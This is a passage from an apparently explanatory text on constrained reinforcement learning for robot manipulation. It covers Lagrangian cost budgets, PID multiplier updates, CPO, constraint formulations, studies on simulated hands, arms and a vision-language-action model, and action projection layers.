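The Lagrange multiplier λ is a non-negative penalty weight. When λ is fixed, the term λd is constant, so the policy that maximises L also maximises the return under the reward "task reward − λ × safety cost". This is the penalised reward from the previous section, and any ordinary learning algorithm can train on it.

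The right value of λ follows from a bound on return. If a policy is within the budget, V − d is at most zero, so its L is at least its return. Therefore, no policy within the budget can have a return greater than the highest L that any policy reaches at a given λ.

| λ | Policy with the highest L | Ceiling on return within the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 10.00 |
| 3 | A | 9.70 |
| 5.56 | A and B tie | 9.44 |
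| 8 | B | 9.64 |
| 20 | B | 10.60 |

The lowest ceiling, 9.44, equals the return of the best mixture. Mathematicians call this strong duality, and it lets an algorithm solve the constrained problem by finding the λ with the lowest ceiling. Kushwaha and colleagues interpret this multiplier as a price. Here it is 5.56, so raising the budget by 0.01 would raise the best return by about 0.056.

One round of training then has four steps:

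1. The robot runs the current policy for a batch of episodes, and the program records reward and cost separately.
2. The algorithm averages each over the batch to estimate the policy's return and its cost per episode.
3. It updates the policy to raise the penalised reward at the current λ.
4. It changes the multiplier to λ + η(V − d), or to zero if that is negative. The step size η is a small positive number that the engineer chooses.

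λ rises when the policy's cost exceeds the budget, which gives safety more weight in the next round, and falls when the cost is below the budget.

PPO-Lagrangian uses PPO for the third step and adds a neural network that predicts future cost. The algorithm takes the amount by which an action's reward exceeded its prediction, subtracts λ times the amount by which the cost exceeded the predicted cost, and updates the policy on the difference. In the experiments in *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026), each round consisted of 20,000 steps, λ started at 0.001, and PPO's usual clipping removed any incentive to change an action's probability by more than 20% in one round.

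For the block, suppose η is 5, λ starts at zero and each round has 100 episodes. Suppose also, unrealistically, that the policy switches at once to whichever of A and B scores higher. Policy A's cost is 0.10 over the budget, so λ rises by 0.5 in each round that uses A. Policy A scores higher for twelve rounds, until λ reaches 6. By then the arm has pressed too hard about 240 times, while the budget allows 120. The policy then switches to B, and λ falls by 0.4 per round until A scores higher again. After that, the pattern repeats every nine rounds, with A used in four and B in five. The average cost over those nine rounds is exactly the budget of 0.10.

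With a budget, nobody therefore has to retune the penalty weight by hand when the task reward changes. If a colleague doubles every task term, λ rises to about 11.1 on its own, although this takes 23 rounds instead of 12. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) lists this insensitivity to reward scale among the main advantages of its Lagrangian method.

The multiplier can also help a policy that has learned to stand still return to the task. The early learner of the previous section presses too hard in 30% of episodes, so λ rises by 1 per round. After two rounds it reaches 2, above the 1.7 at which standing still starts to score higher. Once the arm stands still, it has no violations and λ drops by 0.5 per round. After one such round λ is 1.5, and trying the task scores higher again. With a fixed weight of 2, standing still would have kept the higher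 score. To recover, the policy must still explore enough to touch the block.

Rare violations are harder to handle. Suppose the budget allows a violation in one of every thousand episodes and the policy violates the limit in two. About 82% of batches of 100 episodes then contain no violation, and after each of these the algorithm lowers the multiplier. A batch with a violation raises it by much more, so the corrections are right on average, but they arrive late and irregularly.

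### When a fixed weight is enough

In the running example, the engineer cannot use the final λ as an ordinary penalty weight, because no fixed weight singles out the mixture with 44% of A. At a weight of 5.56, A and B both score 8.89, and so does every mixture of them. A alone is best at slightly lower weights, and B alone at slightly higher ones.

Szepesvári (2020), in the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, calls the belief that maximising one combined reward is enough to solve a constrained problem the "scalarization fallacy". A single reward function always has an optimal policy that involves no randomness. In some constrained problems, however, every optimal policy is random, so an algorithm that maximises one combined reward may return a policy that is not a solution. Szepesvári compares this with rock, paper, scissors. Against an opponent who plays all three at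 random, every strategy does equally well, but only random play leaves the opponent nothing to exploit. Similarly, at a multiplier of 5.56, only the 44% mixture leaves the multiplier unchanged. If the arm settles on A, the next update raises the multiplier, and if it settles on B, the update lowers it.

A fixed weight works when the best policy within the budget needs no mixing. With a budget of 0.02, that policy is B, and any weight between 5.6 and 450 selects it. Real training also produces policies between A and B. Suppose a medium-speed policy D has 0.10 violations and a return of 9.6, which is more than the mixture's 9.44. D then beats both A and B at any weight between 4 and 7.5. But if D returns only 9.3, it beats A only at weights above 7 and B only at weights below 3.75, so no weight selects it. D would still be the best choice for an engineer with a budget of 0.10 who wants a single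 policy instead of a random mixture.

Engineers often want a policy that never chooses actions at random. Szepesvári notes that random choice is hard to defend where people expect accountability and reproducible behaviour. However, a policy without randomness can collect much less reward, and even checking whether one exists within the budget is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently for large problems. With finitely many states and one budget, some optimal policy chooses at random in at most one state.

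Another kind of penalty can replace the budget exactly. Instead of charging for every violation, it charges only for the amount by which the average cost exceeds the budget:

score = R(π) − ρ × max(0, V(π) − d)

For the block, any coefficient ρ above 5.56 makes the 44% mixture the unique best policy. A larger share of A would add more penalty than return, and a smaller share would lower the return without reducing the penalty. Belouadah and colleagues explain that this exactness depends on the kink at the budget. With a smooth penalty such as (ρ/2) × (V − d)², a small excess adds almost no penalty. The best policy then exceeds the budget by 5.56/ρ, which is 0.056 at ρ = 100 and 0.0056 at ρ = 1,000, and never reaches zero. In practice, exact penalties have the drawback that the coefficient must be large enough, and a large coefficient amplifies the noise in the estimated cost. An engineer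 also cannot write such a penalty into a reward function that scores one step at a time, because the excess is defined over many episodes together.

### Why the cost swings around the budget

The alternation between A and B in the worked example comes partly from having only two policies. Real policies change gradually, but their cost still swings above and below the budget. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, traced this to the update rule. The multiplier is a running total of past excesses, so it keeps rising while the cost is over the budget and peaks just as the cost returns to it. The penalty is therefore strongest when no further correction is needed, and it pushes the cost well below the budget. The multiplier then falls until the cost rises back to the budget, by which time the penalty is too weak to hold it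 there. In a simplified model, the policy and the multiplier together obey the equation of a mass on a spring.

Control engineers know this behaviour from controllers that respond only to accumulated error, and they have a standard remedy, the PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative). Applied to the multiplier, with e standing for the current excess V − d, it reads

λ = K_P × e + K_I × (sum of e over all rounds) + K_D × (change in e since the last round)

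with λ again set to zero if the result is negative. The middle term alone is the ordinary update. The first term responds to an excess at once and disappears with it, which damps the swings as friction damps a spring. The last term raises the penalty while the cost is still climbing towards the budget, though Stooke and colleagues warn that it can make training unstable.

In the block example, setting K_P to 30 adds 3 to the multiplier as soon as the algorithm measures policy A's excess of 0.10, so policy B takes over after six rounds instead of twelve. Stooke and colleagues compared the two methods on a simulated four-legged robot that had to press buttons. They found that the ordinary method's cost oscillated throughout training, while the PID version damped the oscillation and sharply reduced violations.

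The accumulated term can still cause problems when the budget is tight and the first policies are bad, because it grows quickly before the robot has learned anything. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) replaces the sum with a weighted average that gives less weight to older excesses.

Researchers also disagree about whether the policy or the multiplier should change faster. Tessler and colleagues proved that their method converges to a policy within the budget if the multiplier changes much more slowly, under certain assumptions about stability and the shape of the cost. Stooke and colleagues point out that with a slow multiplier, many policies may exceed the budget before the penalty takes full effect. Szepesvári argues that a slow multiplier can't work at all when the optimum is a mixture. In a simulation with one state and two actions, where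 the best policy takes each action half the time, a slow multiplier left the policy swinging between the two extremes. With a fast multiplier and a slow policy, the policy settled on the even mixture, but slowly and with oscillations. Szepesvári had not seen a complete proof that a fast multiplier works, and a toy problem without noise is weak evidence about neural networks. The simulation does match the arithmetic of the block example, where a policy that responds at once to a slow multiplier alternates between A and B and never becomes the mixture.

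### Constrained Policy Optimization

In *Constrained Policy Optimization* (CPO), Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) took a different approach. Their algorithm doesn't carry a multiplier over from round to round. At each update it solves a small constrained problem:

- maximise the predicted gain in return,
- keep the current cost plus the predicted change in cost within the budget d,
- keep the average difference between the new and the old policy below δ.

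The last condition defines the trust region. The predictions come from episodes run with the old policy, so they are reliable only for policies that behave much like it. CPO measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two policies choose every action with the same probability and grows as those probabilities move apart.

CPO approximates return and cost as linear near the current policy and the divergence as quadratic, which makes the problem solvable for a neural network with thousands of parameters. It computes the best step under these approximations, then checks the step against the data and shortens it if it breaks one of the conditions. If the policy is already over the budget and no step inside the trust region can bring it back, CPO leaves the reward out of that update and only reduces the cost.

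Achiam and colleagues proved a limit on how far one update can overshoot:

V(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) × γ × ε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest change in expected future cost, across all states, if the new policy chooses one action in a state and the old policy chooses the rest. The formula gives a weak guarantee in practice. With the common settings of δ = 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.99, it permits an overshoot of about 1,400 × ε. Even with an ε of 0.001, the policy could exceed a budget of 0.10 violations per episode by 1.4.

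The experiments, which used simulated walking robots and a simple moving point rather than arms, were more encouraging than the bound. CPO kept the cost close to the limit during training, while a Lagrangian method with the same kind of policy update repeatedly over- or under-corrected. On one task, the Lagrangian method stayed within its budget until the robot learned to run, around the 350th round, and then the cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept the moving point within its budget but could substantially lower its return.

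Achiam and colleagues also compared CPO with fixed penalties. A four-legged robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a safe zone narrower than the circle. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot collected the reward but incurred a very high safety cost. With a weight of 5, it kept the cost low but never learned to earn any reward. CPO found a workable trade-off without anyone choosing a weight. The researchers tried only weights of 1, 5 and 50, so a weight of 2 or 3 might have worked. The result shows that the useful range can be narrow, and an engineer would have to find it again for every new task.

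Tessler and colleagues tested this on six simulated robots that walk, hop or swim, limiting average motor torque to 25%. The table shows results for three of the robots, with torque first and return in brackets.

| Robot | No penalty | Weight 0.1 | Weight 100 | Adjusted multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 37.8% (2,990) | 13.9% (−0.4) | 13.9% (−2.4) | 26.7% (1,547) |
| Swimmer | 30.4% (94) | 32.8% (17) | 2.4% (12) | 24.0% (73) |
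| Walker2d | 24.6% (3,364) | 13.6% (824) | 17.8% (266) | 25.2% (592) |

A penalty weight of 0.1 stopped the HalfCheetah from moving forward but was too small to bring the Swimmer within the limit. The adjusted multiplier did far better on both, although the HalfCheetah ended slightly over the limit. The Walker met the limit without any penalty, yet the adjusted multiplier still reduced its return by more than four fifths, perhaps because the multiplier rose early in training, before the robot had learned an efficient gait. The comparison slightly favours the new method, since the only weights tested below 0.1 were zero and 0.00001.

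### What an average allows

All the methods so far limit only the expected total cost, so individual episodes can still be risky. A budget of 0.10 prevents the robot from always using policy A but lets it use A in 44% of episodes, and in those episodes the block is at the same risk as it was without a budget. Over 1,000 episodes, the budget permits 100 hard presses. If each violation has a cost of 1, they all count equally no matter how hard the press is, as they do with an indicator penalty.

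Designers can state stricter limits. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven formulations, five of which cover the main differences. In the table, c is the safety cost at one step.

| Limit on | Condition | Meaning for the block |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total | average of the sum of c ≤ 0.10 | One hard press per ten episodes, on average |
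| Probability per episode | P(any violation) ≤ 0.10 | At most one episode in ten contains a hard press |
| Expected cost per step | average of c ≤ 0.001 at every step | No moment in the episode is especially risky |
| Total, with certainty | P(sum of c ≤ 1) = 1 | Never more than one hard press in an episode |
| Every step, with certainty | P(c = 0) = 1 at every step | Never a hard press |

The first two are related because the probability of at least one violation can't exceed the expected number of violations. A policy that meets an expected total of 0.10 therefore also meets a probability limit of 0.10, but the reverse isn't true. Suppose one arm presses too hard once in every tenth episode, and another jams in every hundredth episode and presses too hard for ten steps in a row. Both average 0.10 violations per episode, but the first has a bad episode ten times as often. If a single hard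 press ruins the block, the second arm is much better, and only the probability limit distinguishes them.

An average is the wrong measure for some kinds of damage. Kushwaha and colleagues give motor torque as an example of a limit that must hold at every step, because exceeding it once can irreversibly damage the hardware. Only policy C, which stands still, would meet a limit like this on force; A and B would both exceed it. To do better than standing still, the engineer has to know enough about the robot to rule out a bad command before it is carried out. Methods that do this usually alter the robot's actions.

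The choice of limit also determines what researchers can prove. Wachi and colleagues list 18 methods that learn by acting under a limit on expected total cost, and only one has a theoretical guarantee of safety during training. Their table shows no such guarantee for CPO, PPO-Lagrangian or the PID version, though CPO's inventors assessed their method less strictly. For limits that hold at every step with certainty, seven of the eight methods have this guarantee, but they require stronger assumptions about what the robot knows beforehand.

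### Breaking the budget during training

The main objection to Lagrangian methods is that they let the robot exceed the cost budget while it is learning. The multiplier rises only after the cost has gone over the budget, as in the first twelve rounds of the block example. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against mistaking these methods for a hard safety filter and says that physical systems often still need separate safeguards, both in training and in use.

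The objection matters mainly for robots that learn, or keep learning, on hardware. It also matters a little in simulation, because a cost that oscillates around the budget may be above it when training stops.

Most proposed fixes try to shorten the delay. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that even PID multipliers respond late and are too sensitive to their settings. They instead use active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), a control engineering technique that estimates disturbances and compensates for them. In the best cases, they report 74% fewer violations and 67% lower average cost.

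Other methods add a quadratic term to the Lagrangian, which penalises a large excess before the multiplier rises. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) applies this to policies that generate an action by gradually removing noise from a random one. Under the standard Lagrangian, these policies kept returning to actions with high reward and high risk, and the quadratic term reduced the abrupt violations. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar term to stabilise a neural network that assigns a separate multiplier to each state. For the block, this could mean a high penalty near contact and none while the gripper moves through free air.

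Belouadah and colleagues' method, CSPO, also adds an immediate correction, but adjusts its size to how strongly the cost responds to changes in the policy. The correction is smaller when a small change lowers the cost a lot, to avoid overshooting, and larger when the cost hardly responds. It is zero when the cost is within the budget, so the method has the same solutions as the original problem.

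They compared it with eleven other methods on nine simulated navigation and locomotion tasks, each with a cost budget of 25. The table gives the average number of rounds a method took to get back within the budget after exceeding it, with the number of violations in brackets.

| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | PID version | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal (navigation) | 7.1 (112) | 6.5 (144) | 3.1 (66) |
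| CarButton (navigation) | 11.8 (214) | 12.3 (108) | 4.5 (116) |
| Ant (walking) | 14.0 (122) | 8.9 (135) | 5.2 (123) |
| HalfCheetah (running) | 26.3 (110) | 9.3 (118) | 8.2 (40) |

CSPO recovered faster than both in all four tasks, but on Ant it exceeded the budget about as often as the plain method. Recovery would also be slow on a physical robot. A round is 20,000 steps, so an arm that takes 20 actions a second would need about 52 minutes to complete 3.1 rounds over the budget.

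A steadier multiplier can reduce the return. On PointGoal, the PID version ended with a return of 6.4, against 21.8 for PPO-Lagrangian. CPO, designed to stay within the budget at every update, finished over it on at least four of the nine tasks, with an average cost of 33.3 on CarButton. C-TRPO, a 2025 method that reshapes the trust region so that, in theory, it contains only safe policies, exceeded the budget on three of the four navigation tasks. Both methods' guarantees assume accurate cost estimates, which a limited batch of episodes doesn't provide.

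Mani, Pequignot and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPO*, argue that the CMDP has the wrong objective if exploration has to be safe, because its budget applies to the last policy, while the damage during training depends on the summed cost of all the policies before it. They therefore aim to minimise that sum. Before each update, their algorithm looks for a policy close to the current one that performs worse, and computes the direction of improvement from there. In a simplified analysis, this gives more weight to unsafe actions that the policy rarely takes, which have little effect on an ordinary update. Adding the algorithm to several existing methods reduced both total failures and the share of episodes with extreme costs on simulated navigation and locomotion tasks. It doesn't prevent the first failure, because the estimates it starts from still come from experience.

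Formal guarantees during training usually require an initial policy that already meets the limits. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) cites this requirement as an example of the restrictive assumptions behind such guarantees. In block pushing, policy C meets every limit from the first episode, but it learns nothing about contact because the arm stands still.

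## Cost budgets tested on robot hands and arms

Most evidence for cost budgets so far comes from simulated robots that walk or navigate. A hand or arm has to approach and touch things, so a poorly defined safety cost can rule out the task. Jain, Kolb and Ravichandar (2023) encountered this problem in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* when they applied CPO to a simulated robot hand.

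### Keeping a hand on its approach path

The hand, a 24-joint model called Adroit, had to pick up a ball from a table and carry it to a goal region. The policy received rewards for bringing the hand to the ball, lifting the ball, and moving both hand and ball to the goal. It first copied 25 human demonstrations and then improved by trial and error.

The researchers defined the safety cost using a cylinder around the straight line from the hand's starting position to the ball. Each step outside the cylinder added 0.01 to the cost. They lengthened the cylinder by a tenth at both ends because the hand could not learn to grasp without the extra length. The budget was 0.25 per episode, or about 25 violations.

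Jain and colleagues compared CPO with two versions of trust region policy optimization (TRPO), the algorithm CPO extends. One ignored the cost, and the other subtracted it from the reward. At radii of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.03 (metres, in the simulator's usual units), CPO had fewer violations than both, during training and in 500 test episodes afterwards. All the policies succeeded at least 95% of the time, so CPO did not lower its cost by abandoning the task. It needed somewhat more training data. The penalised version of TRPO was tested with only one weight, so a larger penalty might have done as well as CPO.

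Tightening the constraint slowed learning. Training with the smallest radius took significantly more data than with the largest, and lowering the budget from 0.5 to 0.25 or 0.1 had a similar effect. CPO kept the cost at the chosen budget for most of training.

In a third experiment, the researchers raised the cost per violation to as much as 10 and raised the budget in proportion, so the hand was still allowed the same number of violations. This scaling doesn't change which policies stay within the budget, and violations fell at the same rate as before, but the hand took longer to learn the task. This is possibly because the neural network that predicts future cost had to fit much larger numbers.

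The whole study ran in simulation. The cylinder covers only the approach, and the cost does not include force, so a hand that stays on the path but hits the ball hard incurs no cost.

### Arms that avoid an obstacle

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Arm Manipulation with Constrained Markov Decision Process*, Adjei, Tasfi and colleagues (2024) used a simulated UR5, a six-joint industrial arm. Its tip had to reach a goal position while a spherical obstacle moved through the workspace. The arm handled no object. The reward was the negative distance to the goal, and the safety cost was 1 whenever any moving part of the arm entered a larger sphere drawn around the obstacle. If the arm hit the obstacle, it returned to its starting pose while the obstacle continued from its current position, so the arm could not just learn one fixed safe path.

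The baseline was soft actor-critic with a Lagrange multiplier. The new method added a switch, the safety cost c of each recorded step:

objective = (1 − c) × task term + c × λ × cost term

Outside the larger sphere, the policy trains only on the task. Inside it, the policy trains only on reducing cost. Over 6,000 episodes and five training runs, the switch produced fewer violations and fewer collisions than the multiplier alone, and lower budgets reduced both further. Adjei and colleagues report rates of 84% for violation-free and 98% for collision-free episodes. (Their written definition of "violation-free" would make it the higher of the two figures, so it presumably means that the arm never entered the larger sphere.)

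In a CMDP, λ is meant to balance reward against cost in the same situation, but with the switch it never does. It only sets how strongly steps inside the larger sphere influence the network. Outside the sphere, the cost term does nothing to keep the arm out, which may be why the arm entered in about one episode in six but rarely hit the obstacle. The researchers left tests on a physical UR5 to future work, and they note that a noisy cost signal could flip the switch the wrong way. The signal would be noisy on a real arm, where a camera would have to estimate the obstacle's position.

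Two other groups adapted Safety Gym, a library of simulated navigation tasks for constrained methods, to the Panda, a seven-joint research arm. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in a Simulated Robotic Arm* (2023) describes pilot experiments in which constrained PPO learned as good a policy as ordinary PPO and violated the constraints less, but took longer to train. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Objects Manipulation in Safety-Critical Coordinated Tasks* (2025), Khan, Feng and colleagues added grasping. Their simulated Panda had to pick up an object and put it in a cabinet without touching an obstacle. The reward subtracted a small amount for distance and added 2 for first touching the object with both fingers, 3 for keeping hold of it and 5 for lifting it. Each step in contact with the obstacle had a safety cost of 1.

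Ordinary PPO had an average cost of 13.11, and the constrained version 10.96, a reduction of 16%. But Khan and colleagues list a cost budget of 25, which ordinary PPO already met. At costs this low, the update rule should reduce the multiplier to zero, which makes the constrained algorithm the same as the ordinary one. The multiplier started at 1, so it may have had some effect early in training, or the difference may be chance. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the budget made the arm safer. Navigation benchmarks often use the same budget of 25, and the researchers may have kept it without adapting it to the arm. They report a 99% success rate on the training object and between 85% and 95% on four household objects, but do not break these figures down by algorithm.

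### Fine-tuning a vision-language-action model

Each policy above learned one task from a list of positions and angles. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the mug", and outputs robot commands. In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied a cost budget to such a model. They used a PPO-style Lagrangian method to fine-tune SPOC, a model trained to imitate expert behaviour in simulated houses.

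The simulated robot has a wheeled base and an arm, and chooses among 20 commands, such as moving the arm by 2 or 10 centimetres. Picking up an object is a single command, so the policy never controls its grip force. There are three tasks: finding an object, picking one up, and doing both in sequence. The researchers defined five safety costs in advance, each of them 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise:

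- colliding or getting stuck in a tight corner
- hitting something the robot saw earlier but can't see now
- knocking over fragile items near the target
- making a precariously placed object fall
- touching dangerous equipment, such as a lit stove

The budget was 20% of the cost that FLaRe, an earlier fine-tuning method that rewards only task success, had reached by the end of its training. The table shows success rates in houses the robot had not seen in training, with the average safety cost per episode in brackets.

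| Task | Task reward only (FLaRe) | FLaRe with fixed penalty | Cost budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% (12.4) | 75.0% (4.8) | 86.5% (1.9) |
| Pick up an object | 91.2% (7.1) | 91.8% (7.5) | 92.8% (0.4) |
| Find and pick up | 60.5% (43.4) | 45.0% (18.2) | 63.7% (8.1) |

This is the strongest result for cost budgets in manipulation so far. Zhang and colleagues' conference version reports an 83.58% lower cost than FLaRe, measured on the sum of the three costs. Success rose by about three percentage points on average. The fixed penalty, by contrast, lowered success on two tasks and did not lower the cost on the third. The researchers also tested a range of fixed penalty weights, which many earlier comparisons did not do. Every weight that met the cost limit had a lower success rate than the adjusted multiplier.

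A budget set as a fraction of an unsafe policy's cost can still allow many violations. On the combined task, 20% of FLaRe's cost is between eight and nine violations per episode, and the fine-tuned model nearly reached that limit. Halving the budget on the object-finding task reduced the cost further and lowered success slightly.

The training program also adds the five costs together and adjusts a single multiplier. Zhang and colleagues give a breakdown by type, with totals close to those for the object-finding task:

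| Type of violation | FLaRe | Cost budget |
|---|---|---|
| Corner | 7.79 | 0.535 |
| Unseen obstacle | 3.73 | 1.09 |
| Fragile items | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| Precarious object | 0.22 | 0.055 |
| Dangerous equipment | 0.02 | 0.065 |

The first two types make up 96% of FLaRe's cost, so they largely determine the multiplier. Contact with dangerous equipment became more frequent, although the researchers say that all five types improved, which is true in comparison with SPOC (0.218). The numbers are so small that the increase could be due to chance. Even so, a shared budget lets a policy offset contact with a stove by bumping into fewer walls. Separate budgets would prevent this, as would assigning a higher cost to touching a stove than to touching a door frame. Zhang and colleagues list severity weights as future work.

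Some of the lowest costs in the study came from robots that were failing at their tasks. When the researchers changed the order of the instruction, success on the object-finding task fell from 86.5% to 19.5%, while the cost fell from 1.85 to 1.29. On a set of nearly impossible tasks, the fine-tuned model's cost was 2.2 per episode and FLaRe's was 71.7, partly because the fine-tuned model often stopped moving when it found no way forward. Stopping makes sense when a task is impossible, but on a possible task it would be no better than policy C from the running example.

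The researchers tested a policy on a physical two-armed robot in a pick-up task. They replaced the raw camera images with estimated object positions and tuned the simulator to match the robot. They report that the policy avoided obstacles as it had in simulation, but they provide only videos, with no count of successes or violations. They name reliance on simulation as the main limitation.

Later researchers have criticised the Lagrangian step. *ShieldVLA* (2026) attributes both remaining safety violations and excessive caution to it. Its method instead learns to recognise when the robot can still stay safe, pursues the task only in those situations, and trains the robot to recover in all others. On average across five navigation and manipulation benchmarks, its safety cost was 57% lower than SafeVLA's and its success rate was 13 percentage points higher. Others have questioned the fixed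 list of costs, and *SafeDojo* (2026) predicts costs from generated video instead.

### A task made only of constraints

If the algorithm can find the weight of a safety cost, it might find the weights of the task terms too. Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025), in *Constraints as Rewards*, set the task reward to zero and described the whole task as a list of limits. Training then maximises

score = λ₁G₁ + λ₂G₂ + … + λₘGₘ

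where each G is the expected total of one constraint function, which is positive when the robot meets the limit with room to spare and negative when it breaks it. Each limit has its own multiplier.

Sony's Tachyon 3, a robot with six telescopic wheeled legs and no arm, had to stand up from a random pose. The constraints required every leg to be within 1 millimetre and 0.001 radians of its target at the last step, with the body level. The robot also had to avoid falling over, touching the floor with its body, or swinging a leg faster than 2 radians per second.

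Five hand-written rewards failed to bring the simulated robot to the target pose. The constraint method succeeded with only the limits on pose and falling, a restriction made for a fair comparison. The five rewards differed in shape but all had the same penalty of 1 for a fall, and Ishihara and colleagues don't claim that every reward would fail. The learning algorithm also mattered, since PPO-Lagrangian failed on the same constraints. The successful version extended a relative of soft actor-critic that predicts the whole distribution of future returns.

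The researchers then added the other constraints one at a time:

| Constraints | Body contact | Peak leg speed (rad/s) | Final sideways tilt | Pose score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pose, no fall | 0.5% | 3.0 | 3.9° | 0.925 |
| + no body contact | 0.1% | 8.9 | 6.9° | 0.920 |
| + leg speed limit | 1.0% | 1.1 | 3.8° | 0.901 |
| + level body | 0.6% | 1.7 | 0.06° | 0.896 |

Forbidding body contact nearly tripled the peak leg speed, which no constraint yet limited. When the designers also limited leg speed, the body contact returned. With all the constraints in place, the body still touched the floor slightly more often than when nothing forbade it, although the designers had required zero contact. Using multipliers meant that the designers didn't have to choose weights, but they still had to anticipate every harm. Without further training, the physical robot stood up from all 19 starting poses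 they tried.

One clear advantage of the method for an arm is that it can penalize standing still. Suppose an engineer requires the block to reach the goal in 95% of episodes, with at most 0.10 hard presses per episode. Policy C then fails the 95% requirement, and the multiplier on that requirement rises for as long as the arm stands still.

Other features of the experiment may not carry over to arms. Tachyon 3 measures its own joints to check for success, but an arm has to find out where the block is. Training also began close to the upright pose and gradually moved away from it, which gave the robot early successes that an arm may not get before it has learned to make contact. Once a policy meets every limit, training does not favour a faster one. Ishihara and colleagues acknowledge that tasks with something to maximise, such as walking speed, may still need a reward. In a factory, that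 would include the number of parts an arm assembles per hour.

### Force limits and safe successes

The costs in the hand and arm experiments above count positions outside a boundary, collisions with things the robot should not touch, or objects that fall. Most of the tasks are obstacle-avoidance problems, unlike pushing a block. None of the experiments puts a budget on contact force or reports a violation count from a physical arm.

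*ContactRL* (2025) tests a simulated arm that has to touch a person's hand gently. Over 1,000 episodes, CPO broke the safety limits in 2.41% of cases and soft actor-critic with a multiplier in 0.20%. The study's new system also broke them in 0.20% of cases, but its success rate was 87%, well above both. The multiplier method also moved the arm less smoothly than the new system, with about four times the jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes).

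One way to avoid such misreadings is to count only successes that were also safe. *Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion* (2026) uses this as its main measure. An episode that completes the insertion but exceeds the force limit counts as a failure, and its completion time is recorded as the full 25 seconds. On this measure, policy A could not score above about 80%, because it presses too hard in a fifth of its episodes, and policy C would score zero. A separate violation count is still necessary, because the combined figure treats a block the arm never reached and a block it crushed as the same kind of failure.

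Bagci, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-form Action Projection for Constrained World Model Planning in Robotics*, use a similar measure for simulated peg insertion, gear meshing and nut threading. They object to cost budgets for these tasks because a budget lets a policy exceed the force limit at one moment and make up for it elsewhere in the episode. *VLSA* (2025) raises a related objection to SafeVLA, that its multiplier acts only during training and nothing checks a command before the arm carries it out once the robot is in use.

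## Limits enforced on every action

An action-level limit is a rule applied to each command before it reaches the motors. A short program compares the policy's command with a list of these limits and sends the motors either that command or a safer version, so the robot doesn't have to commit a violation to learn from it. The limits apply throughout training, starting with the first episode, and can stay on when the robot goes into use. To write a limit, the engineer has to know enough about the arm and its surroundings to predict what each command will do.

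### Projecting a command onto the nearest safe one

The most direct method replaces an unsafe command with the safe command closest to it. Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana (2017), in *OptLayer*, added this step as the last layer of the policy's neural network. At each step the layer solves

minimise ‖x − p‖² subject to Gx ≤ h

where p is the proposed movement of all the joints, x is the movement sent to the motors, and each row of G and h expresses one limit.

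Suppose a joint may turn at no more than 1 radian per second and receives a command every 0.1 seconds. Each step must then be between −0.10 and 0.10 radians. If the policy outputs a step of 0.14 radians, which would require 1.4 radians per second, the layer sends 0.10 instead. It would send a step of 0.08 or −0.05 unchanged.

For a single joint, projection is the same as clipping. When a limit involves several joints, projection adjusts their steps together. Suppose two joints both lower the gripper, which will hit the table if their steps add up to more than 0.10 radians. Proposed steps of 0.10 and 0.06 are each within the speed limit, but their sum is 0.06 over the table limit. Projection takes 0.03 off each step, giving 0.07 and 0.03, because equal reductions change the command least.

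Pham and colleagues trained a UR5 arm to reach a target without touching an obstacle. They enforced 36 limits on joint position, velocity and torque, and 20 on the distances between the arm, the obstacle and the surroundings. A program read the joint limits from the manufacturer's description file, but the researchers had to build simple shapes around each link by hand to compute distances. In simulation, a policy trained with only a penalty of 100 per collision learned to reach the target but not to avoid the obstacle. With projection, the arm never collided. On the physical arm, the penalty-trained policy knocked over a balloon. In a simpler task with a fixed target, the physical arm learned from scratch for six hours with projection and never touched the cake that served as the obstacle. The arm did not grasp or push anything in these tests.

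### Policies that rely on the correction

In the one-joint example, proposals of 0.12, 0.14 and 0.50 all become 0.10 and earn the same reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing. Training therefore doesn't favor 0.12 over 0.50, and the policy may keep proposing commands that are safe only because the projection corrects them. If an engineer later removes the projection, a proposal of 0.50 will reach the motors unchanged.

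Pham and colleagues compared several ways of learning from corrected commands, measuring how long the simulated arm took to reach an average reward of 700:

| What the algorithm learned from | Episodes | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals, no projection | 5,350 | 7 h 53 min |
| Proposals, with projection | 4,950 | 8 h 49 min |
| Corrected commands only | never | – |
| Both, with a penalty on unsafe proposals | 3,250 | 5 h 48 min |

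They think the third version failed because the corrected commands were too unlike anything the policy would have chosen. The algorithm they used assumes that it is learning from the policy's own choices. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020) found through mathematical analysis that projection generally disrupts Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, but that simple changes to the algorithms can fix this.

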